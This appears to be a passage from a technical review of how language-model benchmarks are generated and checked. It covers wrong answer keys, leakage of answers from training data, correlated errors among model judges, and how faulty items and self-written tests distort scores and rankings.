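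Other human-made benchmarks have similar rates. The Stanford AI Lab team used annotations that mark 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (about 9%) as invalid. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions (8.9%) in MMStar, a test with images, on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option and the key gave another. These are only candidates for wrong keys, since all the models could be wrong.

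BenchMaker's 7.5% fault rate is therefore in the same range as the rates for human-written benchmarks, although each study defines a fault differently. Direct generation without checks seems to produce more faults, especially in mathematics.

For reading questions, model-written keys may even be better than human ones. *Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, presented at an education conference in April 2026, compared human and model-written questions based on RACE, a set of English reading exams. The models' keys contained fewer hallucinations than the human ones, but their wrong options contained more. The result for keys is compatible with BenchMaker's low score in mathematics, because a model can take a reading answer from the passage but has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. The result for wrong options is harder to judge, because they are supposed to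 be false and are faulty only if they are implausible or true, as some in MMLU-Pro are.

### Can models find the wrong keys?

Gema and colleagues used their labelled questions to test how well four models from 2024 could mark each question as "ok" or "not ok". With a simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus found 27% of the faulty questions. When it also received related Wikipedia passages, it found 83%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 27 to 29 out of 100, so most of its additional flags must have been false alarms. GPT-4o found only 35% with the passages.

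Newer models are probably better at catching wrong answer keys, but their results depend heavily on the kind of fault. In the Stanford team's review of GSM8K, OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. Almost all of the faults were grading errors, which a model can spot by comparing two versions of the same answer, without having to know a fact that the benchmark's writer got wrong.

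Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns in many models' results instead of asking one model to judge each question. Models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better on each question. If strong models get a question wrong and weak ones get it right, the key may be wrong. The Stanford team used three statistics of this kind to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for experts to check. In the best case, 84% of the chosen questions were invalid.

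In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flagged questions using a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

A benchmark writer could apply these methods to generated items after running a few dozen models on them. However, the methods would miss a wrong key that most strong models agree with, and a key written by a strong model may be wrong in this way.

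### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both fail. Suppose the checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

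$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checkers each accept 20% of wrong answer keys and their errors are independent, 4% of those keys get past both. That share rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues, who read models' verdicts from their internal activations, found about that correlation between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example above, switching to a different family would reduce the share of false keys that get through from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using two better checkers that each accept only a tenth of false keys would reduce it to 4.2%, even with the higher correlation. In the measurements, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim only slightly less often than same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and they did slightly worse than same-family pairs with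 a second way of reading the activations.

Adding more checkers has a similar limit. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. That gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. Even with an unlimited number of such judges, the figure could not exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found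 a somewhat higher value, about 3.5 independent votes from ten judges, and reports that different families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

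Some of this agreement on wrong answers may come from wrong keys. If two strong models both give the correct answer to a question with a wrong key, the study counts them as making the same mistake. About 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so if a model scores 85%, faulty questions could account for a large part of the 15% it gets wrong. This would increase the measured agreement most for the best models. Wrong keys can't explain all of the agreement, because weaker models, which make many more errors, also agreed more often than chance predicts.

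The same ambiguity arises when every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%) that all 67 models tested failed. Those questions may be hard, the models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when 79 of the same questions were asked without options, there were 10 that every model failed. A whole panel of models is therefore more likely to miss a wrong key when the answer is free text.

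### What a second model needs

The formula and the measurements suggest that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family. A checker can also be more accurate because it has something the generator lacked, such as a source document or a calculator. In a context test, the checker only has to determine whether the passage supports the key. But a second model without a source may make the same mistake as the generator on a closed-book question about an obscure subject.

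If a strong model answers the question without seeing the key and its answer differs from the key, someone should check the item. Agreement makes the key more likely to be correct, but by less than the number of agreeing models suggests.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask a model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. A benchmark writer could test a judge the same way, by asking separately about the key and an option that contradicts it. The test misses a judge that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. For written answers, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and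 data.

### Four models rate a microscopy benchmark

In *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote 2,703 questions about microscope images from research papers, and another model criticised them so that Gemini could improve them. Four models then rated a sample of 200 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are the main evidence of the questions' quality, and they are incomplete evidence.

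| Rater | Correctness of the answer | Scientific accuracy | Quality of the options | Clarity of the question | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 3.80 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 4.18 | 3.93 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.72 | 4.86 | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.81 | 4.90 | 4.77 | 4.35 | 4.74 |

Xiao and colleagues report an average of 4.08 and call the ratings strong evidence of near-expert quality, but the figures in the table average about 4.28. Neither average is a good measure of how many keys are wrong. GPT-5.5 could have averaged 4.03 for correctness by giving 24% of the answers the lowest rating and the rest the highest, or by giving nearly every answer a 4 because of minor doubts. Publishing the number of answers at each rating would help distinguish these cases, but only a comparison with experts' verdicts on the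 same questions would show how far to trust the ratings.

The two most generous raters also have a connection to the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro is from the same family as the generator, and Qwen is made by Alibaba, where the researchers work. Models are known to favour text from their own family, which could explain at least Gemini's ratings, but these two models may simply be more lenient in general. Having all four models rate questions written by human experts would help separate the two explanations.

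The ratings are more useful for comparing qualities of the same questions, because a lenient rater is probably lenient about every quality. All four models rated clarity lowest, which suggests improving it first.

GPT-5.5 also scored unexpectedly low when it took the test, answering 55% of the questions exactly right, compared with 71% for the older GPT-5.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it had become more cautious. But it was also the harshest rater, and a model that disagrees with many keys would get a low score and give low ratings, whether the model or the keys were wrong. A microscopist could find out which by checking the questions where GPT-5.5 and the key disagree.

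## Generating from documents, programs and replaced names

In direct generation, the model has to supply the facts as well as the question. Other methods take the facts from an article, a piece of code, a database, or an existing item whose names have been changed. Most of these methods still use a model to word the question, and some also use it to choose the answer, so some of the faults remain.

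### Articles and code that the answering models do not see

Li and colleagues' AutoBencher gives the question generator information that the answering models don't receive. For history, economics and science, it searches Wikipedia for articles on a topic, and GPT-4 Turbo writes questions and answers from them. For mathematics, the model writes each question together with Python code whose output is used as the answer key. A full run costs about $15.

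Code prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still has to write a program that fits the question, and the question may be trivial. One published item asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The answer key correctly lists 1.0, since every number in the first set is odd and every number in the second is even.

Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the items. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Doctoral students in computer science checked the mathematics items. For the other subjects, GPT-4 Turbo picked out the paragraph that seemed to contain the answer, and crowdworkers checked the answer key against it. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, the crowdworkers received the whole article.

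This procedure tests whether the key matches the article, but not whether the question makes sense. One garbled science question asks for the carbon isotope ratio of buried organic matter "below normal". The key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal", a figure that may well be in the article.

Poor wording may also explain part of AutoBencher's difficulty. Li and colleagues paid people, who also had access to Wikipedia, to write questions on the same topics. The best model got 13% of the human-written economics questions wrong, compared with 32% of the generated ones. In science the figures were 27% and 48%, and in history 27% and 44%. The generated questions may ask about more obscure details, but unclear wording would also raise the error rate. Wrong answer keys, at a rate of 5%, are too rare to explain the gap.

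The articles made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without them, the median model scored 95%. This is better evidence than the comparison with LM-Examiner, because the generator and the subject stayed the same. However, Li and colleagues did not have people check the answer keys of the questions written without articles, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the articles improved the keys' accuracy.

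### Quotations that support the answer

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, required the generator to support each answer with exact quotations. Their system splits documents into passages and gives each passage to several models, along with a summary of the whole document. Each model writes questions, answers and quotations, and a program then looks for the quotations in the passage. If a quotation $c$ and a stretch of the passage $s$ have $m$ matching characters, their similarity is

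$$\frac{2m}{|c| + |s|},$$

where the bars denote length. An exact quotation scores 1. The program takes the best match for each quotation, averages the scores for an item, and discards the item if the average is not above 0.85.

This check catches made-up quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the answer. Suppose a generator wrote an item on the Starwake passage with the incorrect answer key that Kel Varrin is still a chancellor. The item would get a perfect score if the generator quoted the words "Kel Varrin founded the Starwake Exchange".

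Twenty trained annotators assessed 2,000 YourBench questions, with three people rating each one. A question was valid if most of its raters found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source alone. About 85% were valid, but the rate varied widely between the models that wrote them. OpenAI's o3 mini had the 96% validity rate, but its questions scored only 0.26 out of 1 for diversity. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 for diversity and 81% for validity, and DeepSeek V3 scored about 0.90 for diversity and 90% for validity. The 15% of invalid questions is not comparable with AutoBencher's 5% error rate, because the YourBench annotators rejected unclear questions even if the answer key was right.

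Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used a simpler method. A model lists the topics in each section of a document, then writes one question per topic, with an answer and a justification. The researchers reviewed 120 questions that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had written from six textbooks. They found 111 completely correct, which gives a fault rate of 7.5% and a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. The text fully supported only 104.

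Most of the unsupported items either referred to the text or contained correct information that the model had added. For example, one rejected answer describes the protective layer on stainless steel as chromium oxide, but the textbook passage mentions chromium and calls the layer only an oxide. The answer is correct, so the model apparently added the detail from memory. This does no harm in a closed-book test, but in a test that supplies the passage, a reader who kept strictly to it could be marked wrong.

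A source document makes the facts it contains much more likely to appear in an item, but it does not keep other facts out. Majurski and Matuszek found that OpenAI's o4-mini often expanded on the source from its own knowledge, while Microsoft's phi-4 commonly added irrelevant content.

The fault rate of 7.5% equals the rate in the hand check of BenchMaker, which corrects its own items and uses no documents. The two checks covered different subjects and used different criteria, but the match is a reason not to assume that documents always produce better answer keys than repeated checking does.

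### Agreement with tests written by people

Another way to judge generated items is to check whether models score similarly on them and on a human-written test. Shashidhar and colleagues imitated seven MMLU subjects, using a few Wikipedia pages for each, for less than $15 in total. They then tested eight models on both versions. When scores were averaged over the subjects, the models ranked in the same order on both versions, a rank correlation of 1.00. Across the 56 individual pairs of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30.

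The perfect agreement is partly luck. On the generated version, the models in second, third and fourth place scored within 0.6 points of each other, and a few different questions could have reordered them. The models tested also ranged from weak ones from 2023 to much stronger ones from 2024, and almost any reasonable test would separate the weak from the strong.

The subject scores are more informative about the questions. On the generated social science questions, six of the eight models scored between 48% and 52%, although their sizes ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The same six scored 83% to 92% on the original questions. Scores bunch together like this when many answer keys are wrong or many questions have no clear answer, since no model can then do well. Questions about very obscure details could have the same effect, so a person would have to read the questions to identify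 the cause.

In virology, by contrast, seven of the eight models scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals. An unusually high share of MMLU's virology questions have wrong answer keys, so the generated version may have more accurate ones.

Majurski and Matuszek compared their questions with those in 12 human-made datasets. The rank correlation between models' average scores on the generated and human-made questions was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions from a mix of generators, but only 0.61 for open-ended questions. The correlation between accuracies was 0.74 for the mixed multiple-choice set and ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 for individual generators. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because a model had rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the passage.

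GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest figure, 0.28, and its questions were so easy that every model scored nearly 100%. It tended to write very long questions, and models generally scored higher on long questions than on the human versions. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. A question needs added detail to be clear without its passage, so fixing ambiguity can make the answer easier to guess or remember.

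### Questions built from a graph

A model that receives a whole document still decides what to ask and how many steps the answer needs. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, leave less of this to the model. They start with Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and use GPT-4.1 mini for the steps that need a language model:

1. The program extracts a sentence with citations and splits it into separate claims.
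2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. The program downloads the cited pages, and the model checks whether they support the claim. Many pages fail because they are offline or the evidence is in a video.
4. The model turns the supported claims into a graph of linked facts, such as a coach, a team and a record.
5. The program hides one named entity, which becomes the answer.
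6. The model builds the question one link at a time, then checks that it has only one answer and tidies the wording.

The program makes a two-step question by joining two graphs. If the hidden answer in one graph is a visible name in the other, a reader has to work out that name before answering the main question. The program also disguises some details, for instance by changing "Cristiano Ronaldo" to "C. Ronaldo" or a date to "9 months ago". A relative date makes sense only if the reader knows when the question was written, so Do and colleagues include that date in the prompt.

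The program can also make unanswerable questions on purpose by replacing a surname, date or other detail with a false one. The answer key records the false premise, and the correct response is to point it out. When a question is unanswerable by accident, models are instead penalised for the benchmark's mistake. Even with retrieved documents, GPT-5 spotted only about half of the false premises. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 spotted many, but partly because they flagged questions too readily, including valid ones, so the count alone can mislead.

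The process produced 1,838 questions for about $18, or one cent each. Pairs of students checked 200 of them and passed 189, or 94.5%. Of the 11 that failed, ten were badly formed and one had an invalid answer. The confidence interval for the fault rate is about 3% to 10%. Most of the bad questions came from mistakes the model made when turning the source into a graph, such as losing a detail.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a language model to write its questions. The program picks random entities from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries, and favours less common types so that the test doesn't consist mostly of people. It discards entries with fewer than three usable facts, then puts three facts into a fixed template. For the actor Robin Williams, the template asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes his occupation,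 place of birth and children. It adds "1951–2014" in case other people have the same name.

No model can make up a fact in this question or its key, but mistakes and gaps in Wikidata end up in the key, for example if the database lists only one of someone's occupations. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata covers some cultures and languages poorly. They report no human check of the questions or keys.

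The long answers are harder to grade. One part of the grader compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description to check whether it is about the right entity, and its judgments matched people's 79% of the time. Another part uses language models to check the three facts, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time. A fixed template therefore moves much of the uncertainty from writing the questions to grading the answers.

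### Public sources still leak

A source document helps the generator write a correct answer key, but the question is still useless for testing whether a model uses the supplied context if that model trained on the same article.

For AutoBencher, Li and colleagues wanted closed-book questions on important subjects, so they required Wikipedia topics with at least 500,000 page views. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 67% of the economics questions without the articles. This is no fault in a closed-book test, but the 67% would be leakage if someone reused the questions to test reading.

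Writing questions from recent documents reduces the share a model can answer without the source, but many remain answerable. Do and colleagues drew on 1,000 Wikipedia articles from 2024 and 1,000 from 2025. Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 48% of the valid questions dated 2024 and 30% of those dated 2025. Robertson and colleagues list October 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training knowledge, so its training data could not have included sources from 2025. However, new articles often repeat old facts, and a model can sometimes guess the rest. With retrieved documents, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 81% on the 2024 questions and 84% on the 2025 questions, a much larger gain for the newer set.

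Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025 for the same reason. Those documents were new to the models of early 2025, but developers may since have trained newer models on them. A benchmark based on recent documents therefore has to be replaced regularly. Private documents would last longer, as long as nobody publishes the questions with their answers.

### Replacing the names

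SeedRG, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the reasoning of an old question and removes the familiar facts. It takes an item from HotpotQA, WikiHop or QASC as a "seed" and changes it in five steps:

1. A model draws the question and the context as graphs, with names as nodes and relations as links.
2. For each name, the model proposes a replacement of the same type that other models are unlikely to know: a composer for a composer, or a city for a city.
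3. The pipeline makes the same substitutions in the question, the context and the key.
4. It draws the graphs again and rejects the item if their structure has changed.
5. A model answers the new question three times without the context. If any response contains the answer, the pipeline tries different names.

The rewritten passage renames the Hurlingham Reggae Band as Mellow Vibes Harmony and changes its singer's nationality to Galician-Welsh. Changing the nationality, which is the answer to the question, matters as much as changing the band's name, because a model that recognised the original would still have to read the new passage to answer correctly.

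The model invents only the names and takes the relations between them from the seed, so it has fewer opportunities to contradict real facts than if it wrote a whole passage. However, faults in the seed survive. Replacing the names in HotpotQA's garbled item about Gorbachev's forum, for example, would leave the item garbled.

The structure check is approximate. Graphs with the same structure would have the same number of nodes and links, but Liu and colleagues report differences of up to 5%. A model also draws the graphs, and it may produce different graphs for similar texts.

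They also tested whether structure affects difficulty by rewriting passages from their graphs. Accuracy hardly changed when the rewrite kept the links, but fell when it rearranged them. They conclude that structure governs difficulty, but rearranging the links also changes which facts are true in the passage, and they do not say whether they wrote new answer keys. If they kept the old keys, some of the drop would come from questions that the passage no longer answered.

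The table shows the results, in percent.

| Style | Answering model | Replaced names, no context | Replaced names, with context | Original, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 1 | 43 | 84 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 73 | 93 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 51 | 81 |
| WikiHop | GPT-5 | 11 | 57 | 83 |
| WikiHop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 79 | 93 |
| WikiHop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 57 | 81 |
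| QASC | GPT-5 | 14 | 85 | 93 |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 86 | 99 |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 92 | 98 |

Leakage was between 1% and 17%, and Liu and colleagues found no contradictions. Both results are much better than with direct generation, but accuracy with the context also fell in every case.

### What three trials let through

The three trials in the last step remove questions that the filtering model nearly always answers correctly, but they are less reliable at removing questions it answers correctly only sometimes. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the question survives with probability $(1-p)^3$.

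| Chance of a correct answer per trial | Survives 3 trials | Survives 9 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 39% |
| 30% | 34% | 4% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost never |

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and no chance of answering the others. Without a filter, it would get 15% right on average. After three trials, about 67 of every 100 questions remain, and it would get about 8% of those right, so the filter roughly halves the leakage. If the model always gives its most likely answer instead of sampling, the three trials are effectively one, and the filter is even less effective.

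More trials with the same model don't catch facts that only another model knows. Liu and colleagues generated their benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and presumably used it for the filter too. On the 74 HotpotQA questions with replaced names, GPT-5 then answered one correctly without context, Gemini three and Claude ten. Claude may have recognised more of the names or guessed where GPT-5 answered "Unknown".

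Without documents, GPT-4.1 mini, which helped write the IRB questions, answered only about 12% of those from 2024, while GPT-5 answered 48%. A filter that removed the questions GPT-4.1 mini could answer without documents would therefore have kept most of those GPT-5 could answer.

Filtering questions with every model that will take the test would lower leakage for those models but not for models released later, which might then look better at reading than they are. It is safer to measure leakage again for each new model and publish it beside the score.

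### Why accuracy with the passage fell

GPT-5's accuracy with the context fell from 84% on the original HotpotQA questions to 43% on the ones with replaced names. Its answerability gain was therefore 42 points, compared with 50 for direct generation. Gemini's gain of 47 points was also slightly below its gain of 50 on the originals. Liu and colleagues describe SeedRG's gains as consistently the largest, but this is true of seven of the nine comparisons. GPT-5's drop in accuracy is too large to be chance, though the differences in gain could be, given so few questions.

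SeedRG is meant to cause part of this drop, since GPT-5 could answer half of the original questions from memory and some of its 84% therefore did not come from reading. But memory does not explain the whole drop. On the originals, GPT-5 got 37 of 74 questions right without the passage and 62 with it, so with the passage it answered at least 25 (68%) of the 37 it had missed. With replaced names, it missed 73 questions without the passage and answered at most 32 (44%) of those with it. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at least 73% on the originals and at most 54% with replaced names.

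On WikiHop and QASC, the same calculation shows no clear loss for GPT-5. Something about the HotpotQA items in particular seems to have made them harder or broken them. There are several possible causes:

- **Missed substitutions.** A passage may refer to the same person by full name, surname and nickname. If the pipeline replaces only one of these, the reader can no longer connect the facts.
- **Lost background knowledge.** A model that recognises a real singer and band may find the link between them more easily, even if it doesn't know the answer.
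- **Names that no longer fit.** A new city may not be in the new country, or a new name may not suit a clue in the text.
- **Strict grading.** A grader might reject "Galician" when the key is "Galician-Welsh".

Broken items cannot explain all of GPT-5's errors. With the context, Claude correctly answered 54 of the same 74 questions, including at least 22 of the 42 that GPT-5 missed, though Claude may have guessed a few. But Claude missed 20 questions, compared with five of the originals, so some items may well be faulty.

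Lost background knowledge is probably not enough to explain the rest, since the fictitious variants in MemoReason reduced accuracy only modestly.

Most of these causes would be easy to tell apart. A program can search the new passages for leftover original names. A person can read the 20 questions that Claude missed, check whether the passage supports the key, and regrade the rejected answers. To isolate the effect of background knowledge, a researcher could replace the names with famous ones instead of unknown ones and change the answers to match. If accuracy recovered, unfamiliar names would be the main problem. If it stayed low, the substitution process would be the more likely cause.

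### Worlds written by a program

A program can also invent the facts, so the benchmark doesn't need a real source or an old question. For example, it might create a town of 200 people, form their names from random syllables, assign them parents and siblings, and give each person one of 20 jobs. It then uses templates to write a short passage about each person, with sentences such as "Tovan Ressik's sister is Imra Ressik" and "Imra Ressik is a baker".

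To write a two-step question, the program follows two links, from Tovan to his sister and from her to her job. The question is "What is the job of Tovan Ressik's sister?" and the answer key is "baker". The program can also count the possible answers. If Tovan has two sisters with different jobs, it discards the question or asks for both jobs. It can just as easily detect when a passage omits a fact needed to answer the question.

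This removes the main causes of wrong answer keys and leakage, and a new random town is easy to generate. A model can still guess some answers correctly. With 20 equally common jobs, a blind guess is right 5% of the time, but if half the town are farmers, guessing "farmer" is right half the time. The program's rules can also make answers easier to guess. If siblings always have the same surname, a reader can guess who Tovan's sister is without finding the sentence about her.

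Passages made of fixed sentences are less realistic and much easier to read than ordinary documents, so a high score might not carry over to a company's reports or emails. A language model could rewrite the passages in a more natural style, but it might drop or add a fact, and someone would have to check the answer keys again. An error in the program would also affect every question of the same type, whereas a model's mistakes are more scattered, but a person would need to find the program's error only once.

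### Which method suits which test

The choice depends mostly on whether the answer should come from the model's memory or from the passage.

| Source of the facts | Closed-book test | Context test |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's memory (direct generation) | Risky for obscure facts, and too easy for familiar ones | Poor: many items leak or contradict known facts |
| Public documents | Good, if someone checks the wording and a sample of keys | Weak: the key is usually right, but models may know the answer |
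| Documents newer than the models' training data | Unsuitable, except to test whether a model admits that it doesn't know | Good for a while, if a test without context confirms low leakage |
| Code that computes the answer | Good for mathematics | Useful for calculations on data in the passage |
| A database of real facts | Good, but depends on the database and the grader | Weak, for the same reason as public documents |
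| An old item with replaced names | Unsuitable, because the facts are false | Good for low leakage, but people should check that the passage still gives the answer |
| A fictional world written by a program | Unsuitable, except to test whether a model declines to answer | Good for controlled tests of reading and reasoning, less so for realistic documents |

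## What faulty questions do to scores and rankings

Most people use a benchmark to find out which model is better. Faulty questions nearly always change the scores, but they change the ranking only if some models gain more from them than others.

### Faults that favour no model

Yuan and colleagues, the developers of BenchMaker, worked out the simplest case. Suppose that a share $K$ of the items is faulty. Models A and B answer shares $a$ and $b$ of the sound items correctly, and on a faulty item each matches the answer key with the same probability $p$. Their observed scores are then

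$$\hat a = (1-K)\,a + Kp, \qquad \hat b = (1-K)\,b + Kp.$$

The term $Kp$ disappears when one score is subtracted from the other, which gives the true gap:

$$a - b = \frac{\hat a - \hat b}{1-K}.$$

Faults of this kind shrink the gap but do not reverse it, except by chance. To judge the role of chance, Yuan and colleagues divide the gap by its standard error. For $N$ items,

$$z = \frac{(\hat a - \hat b)\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{\hat a(1-\hat a) + \hat b(1-\hat b)}}.$$

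Models A and B have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65 in a hypothetical 500-item test. If 100 of the items are faulty and each model matches the answer key on a quarter of them, A scores $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.61$ and B scores 0.57. The table compares this test with a sound one and with the 400 items left after removing the faulty ones.

| | 500 sound items | 500 items, 100 faulty | 400 sound items |
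|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Score of B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| $z$ | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.51 |

When a fifth of its items are faulty, the test separates the two models about as well as 290 sound items would. At that fault rate, a researcher would need about 860 items to get back to a $z$ of 1.69.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that faults of this kind leave the statistical significance of a ranking unchanged. This is correct only for fixed observed scores, where correcting for $K$ divides both the gap and its standard error by $1-K$, so $K$ cancels. Observed scores of 0.61 and 0.57, for example, give a $z$ of 1.29 for any assumed $K$. But the faults have already reduced that gap, which would probably have been larger on a sound test.

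The last step of the derivation also contains a mistake. Yuan and colleagues give the probability that A is better as $1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a $z$ of 1.29 that is 10%, even though A had the higher score. Their formula gives a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. The probability that A is better is about $\Phi(z)$, or 90%, if there was no prior reason to favour either model.

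The formula for $z$ also assumes that the two models answered different questions. Models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones right and wrong, so the formula understates how reliable the gap is. If A alone is right on 10% of the 500 sound items and B alone is right on 5%, $z$ is 2.9 instead of 1.69.

### Faults that some models handle better

The weakest assumption is that all models do equally well on the faulty items. Without it, the observed gap is

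$$\hat a - \hat b = (1-K)(a-b) + K(p_A - p_B),$$

and the weaker model comes out ahead if

$$p_B - p_A > \frac{1-K}{K}\,(a-b).$$

In the example, B's match rate on the faulty keys would have to be at least 20 percentage points higher than A's. With fewer faulty keys or a wider true gap, B would need a larger advantage.

Studies of corrected benchmarks suggest that fixing errors often changes rankings little. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that, on a sample of difficult images, accepting corrected labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. The rankings before and after had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, which means that about 95% of model pairs kept their order. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of code efficiency, summarises similar work by Northcutt and colleagues on two standard image collections. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings on the full test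 sets. Smaller models overtook larger ones only when the researchers increased the share of previously mislabelled images. The larger models had learned the systematic labelling errors in their training data, so they had matched more of the wrong labels.

Rankings changed much more in a test of database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected 48 of 100 items taken from BIRD, which asks for SQL queries, and retested 16 systems. The systems moved by an average of five places. One rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another fell from second to eleventh. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. Sampling can't explain most of the change, because rankings on the uncorrected 100 items were similar to those on the full benchmark, with a correlation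 of 0.85.

Several of the annotators' reference queries counted duplicate entries more than once. Some systems made the same mistake and scored points for it, while systems that wrote the correct query did not. Jin and colleagues also reworded some of the questions, so wrong reference queries account for only part of the change. But when nearly half the items are faulty, the weaker of two systems can rank higher if its advantage on those items is only slightly larger than the stronger system's lead on the sound ones.

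### When the weaker model wrote the key

A generated benchmark gives one model an obvious advantage of this sort. Suppose that B, the weaker model in the example, wrote the test. When B takes it, it repeats its own mistake on 70% of the faulty items, while A still matches only 25% of them:

$$\hat b = 0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.66, \qquad \hat a = 0.61.$$

B now scores five points higher, although it is actually five points worse. The formula for $z$ gives 1.64 in B's favour, which a reader would take as about 95% confidence in the wrong order. A larger test with the same fault rate would make that order look even more certain. With 2,000 items, $z$ would be about 3.3, because more items reduce random error but not bias.

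The result depends heavily on the fault rate. The hand check of BenchMaker's items found a rate of 7.5%. At that rate, A would still lead, 66.6% to 65.4%, but would lose most of its five-point advantage.

The 70% figure is illustrative but plausible. Kim and colleagues found that different models gave the same answer to 60% of the MMLU questions they both got wrong, and to 42% in a second set where most questions had ten options. A model should agree with itself more often than with another model. These results also suggest that 25% may be too low for A. If A matched half of the faulty keys, the two models would tie at 0.66.

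Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key. They used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' MMLU answers, then compared these marks with the official ones. Each marker overstated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. It understated the scores of more accurate models, which lost a mark whenever they were right and the marker was wrong. A generator that writes its own key can therefore make better models look worse than they are.

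### Measuring self-bias

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of BenchMaker's developers, measured how much models gain from taking their own tests. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote benchmarks with BenchMaker and then took the benchmarks from all seven.

Generated tests differ in difficulty, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on a human-written one. If the reference models average 60% on both tests, a model that gets 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one has a self-bias of $1.1 - 1.0 = 0.1$.

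The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, these would be gains of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

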